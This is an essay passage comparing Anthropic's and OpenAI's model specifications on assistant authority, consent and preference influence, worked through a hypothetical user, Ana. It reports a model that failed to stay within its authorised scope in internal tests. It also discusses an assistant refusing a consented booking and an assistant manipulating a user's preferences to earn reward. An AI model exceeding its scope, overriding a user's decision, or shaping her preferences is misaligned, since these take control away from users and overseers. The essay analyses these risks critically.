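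Anthropic's constitution also uses a mild form of idealisation when it says Claude may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the constitution, has doubts about idealised values that apply here. If Ana's reflection could end at either u2 or u3, she would endorse relying on the assistant for her letters at u2 but reject it at u3.

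OpenAI is more exact about the limits of a model's authority. Before a complex task, the model and the user should agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, and the model first confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. The model must stay within the agreed scope even if an action outside it "seems to be in the user's best interest". Under this rule, an assistant that was certain of u1 would still not have permission to book the implant.

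Another example resembles option D, the letters. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model may suggest how to approach the peer but must never send a message on its own initiative.

Anthropic addresses the same limits by asking Claude to respect users' right to decide about matters "within their own life and purview". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still do it the user's way. These examples are less precise than an agreed budget and deadline. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance for settings where Claude acts more autonomously.

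The two companies differ less on when a model should ask questions. Anthropic wants Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, but considers unnecessary questions during simple tasks a fault. OpenAI tells a model to make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and seek confirmation before potentially harmful actions if the instruction looks mistaken or its origin is unclear. OpenAI also worries that people who have to confirm every trivial step will start approving everything automatically.

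If the problem is ignorance and Ana's three candidate functions are equally likely, asking about the implant is worth 17.3 units on average when she considers the question and −19 when she approves without reading it. If she approves without reading a fraction r of the time, asking is worth 17.3 − 36.3r, which is less than the 6 units of the shorter week once r exceeds about 31 percent. An assistant that had trained her to click "yes" automatically that often would do better not to ask about the implant.

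When goals are unclear, OpenAI wants agents to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. For example, an agent asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. If the agent is still uncertain about the user's priorities, it should make assumptions that are acceptable "across plausible scenarios". This resembles the worst-case rule for choosing among Ana's utility functions, and like that rule, it requires someone to judge which scenarios are plausible.

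Anthropic is more worried about excessive caution and says unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. It still doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks for them. Ana's implant is permanent under all three functions, but it may not be a harm, since under u1 it is the best thing that could happen to her. An assistant can follow a rule about permanent actions before anyone knows which function is right, but to follow a rule about permanent harm it needs some view of what the implant is worth. If it thought the implant harmful, it might refuse to book it even after Ana had agreed, which would conflict with her right to decide about her own life.

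### Whether models keep to the rules

Neither company claims that its models follow its document perfectly. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals. According to SiliconANGLE, one of the main reasons for the rewrite was that Claude had difficulty applying the earlier guidelines to new situations.

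Anthropic prefers judgement to rules partly because it believes that training a model in a narrow behaviour often changes its character broadly. For example, it suggests that a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The constitution presents the broader claim as Anthropic's current understanding. Puri and Prakash's reward model learned to favour harmful advice in one field and then favoured it in seven others, which is consistent with the claim. But their experiment gives no evidence that good judgement generalises better than rules do.

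In the study by Bonagiri, Plaut and others, written instructions about when to quit made language models safer, but those instructions were in the prompt and addressed the problem the tasks tested. Applying a general specification learned in training is harder, because the model must first recognise that the specification covers a case nobody described.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had published its rule about scope a year earlier, so a clear written rule was evidently not enough. The model went beyond a stated limit, which is a different failure from judging poorly in a case the rules leave open. By November 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI was recommending the newer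 GPT-6.2 family for production use, though their release alone doesn't show how well these models respect their limits.

One advantage of norms about roles is that researchers can test whether an assistant follows them even where the user's preferences have gaps. If Ana has no view of the implant, a gold model has nothing to represent, but researchers can still check whether the assistant asked her before booking it. A good test would use requests that the specification doesn't mention, where people disagree about the best outcome but agree about who should decide. It would measure the proportion of cases in which the model left the decision to that person.

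### Assigning a decision without ranking the outcomes

One objection is that people developed the norms for assistants from familiar cases too. A human secretary could not predict which order of facts would make his employer agree to surgery, or write to forty of her friends in an evening in a perfect imitation of her style. "Handle my correspondence" was a clear instruction partly because nobody could carry it out like that. So the norms may give conflicting answers in the same situations where the user's values do.

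One reply is that a norm can settle who decides without settling which outcome is better. A surgeon who offers an entirely new operation doesn't know how the patient will come to value it, but he knows that he needs her consent. Extending the consent rule to the new operation takes much less information than ranking its results.

In Ana's case, the role divides the options into those that the assistant may choose by itself and those that require her agreement. Suppose she has delegated ordinary scheduling, including the choice between her present routine and the shorter week:

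| Option | What the role requires | Utility the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| A: present routine | Nothing further, since she delegated scheduling | 5 |
| B: shorter week | Nothing further, since she delegated scheduling | 6 |
| C: implant | Her consent, since it permanently alters her body | None |
| D: assistant writes to friends | Her consent, since it speaks in her name | None |

The assistant arranges the shorter week and tells Ana that the other two options exist. It never has to extend her utility function, because every option it may choose alone lies inside the domain. The worst-case rule with its zero point at A or B leads to the same choice, but only because u2 and u3 rank the new options low. In this role, the assistant needs no pessimistic function and can go ahead once Ana agrees. Waiting for her decision about the implant still makes her worse off if u1 is correct.

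Consent also differs from evidence of a preference. When Ana's preferences have a gap, her "yes" can give permission even if it reveals no earlier preference. She can authorise the letters as an experiment without being sure that she wants them.

This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The assistant still has to recognise when an option would alter Ana's body or involve speaking in her name, and some unfamiliar cases will be hard to classify. If Ana once told it to keep up with her messages, it might treat the letters as part of the scheduling and correspondence she had already delegated. She would then lose 6 units a week under u3, even though the assistant believed it was following the rules. Still, it has to extend only a few concepts, and it can usually ask when it is unsure about one. Ana could also reply that she hasn't decided, which the mentor in the theorems about asking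 for help cannot do.

The assistant then needs a default while Ana thinks. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict, and for now inaction leaves her with a familiar week. If the implant and the letters were the only options, the assistant's role would still require leaving the decision to her, but it wouldn't settle what the assistant should do if she couldn't decide.

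Even with Ana's consent, her friends may object to receiving the letters. Anthropic tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it isn't acting for, so the letters might have to disclose who wrote them. Disclosure wouldn't restore the personal attention that Ana values under u3, but her friends would at least know what they were reading.

Someone also has to decide how to divide the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for standards that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a step in that direction, in which the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't. The survey was a consultation, since OpenAI kept the final decision. Ana could move more options into her own column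 by giving narrower instructions, but the developer determines how many she can move out of it.

### Influence on preferences that are still forming

Leaving the decision to Ana protects her less if the assistant can shape what she decides. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should treat this influence as the central problem of alignment. In their view, preferences have several layers, change over time and form partly through interaction, including with AI systems. A person has immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and more abstract values, and these can conflict. Ana may want her unanswered messages dealt with tonight and also want to be someone who writes to her friends herself.

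Kanwal and Tran review psychological research that bears directly on gaps. After people choose something, they often come to value it more and the rejected option less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the assistant persuades Ana to try the letters for a month, she may end up liking them partly because she chose them. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard about survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference influences how it forms.

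They therefore model alignment as a control problem. If w is the state of the world, p the state of Ana's preferences and a the assistant's action, we can sketch the idea as

w′ = f(w, a) and p′ = g(p, w, a),

where the primes mark the next moment. An assistant that only tries to satisfy p ignores the second equation. Worse, if it is rewarded for later satisfaction, it can succeed by changing p to suit whatever it has done. Kanwal and Tran instead want to regulate the whole path that a person's preferences take. It should be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to her on reflection, and it should leave her more able to act when the future is uncertain.

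These conditions would rule out an assistant that frightened Ana into having the operation. But honest paths to u2 and u3 could both meet all of them, so the conditions can't be used to choose between the two. Describing this as control is also somewhat dangerous. A system that steers Ana's preferences towards a good path needs a standard for good paths, and it may exercise more power over her than one that misjudges what she wants. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, but people can argue with those institutions in public, which is harder when the influence is in a private conversation.

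Limits on how the assistant may influence Ana look easier to apply than a target for what she should prefer. Anthropic forbids Claude to manipulate users psychologically "against their own interests", a phrase that is unclear if it is undecided whether the implant is in Ana's interests. But Anthropic's examples of manipulation include false urgency, threats and the exploitation of emotions, and the assistant can avoid these without knowing how good the implant would be for her. It could also tell her that the order of the two accounts may affect her answer, let her choose which to hear first, and wait a few weeks before treating her consent as final.
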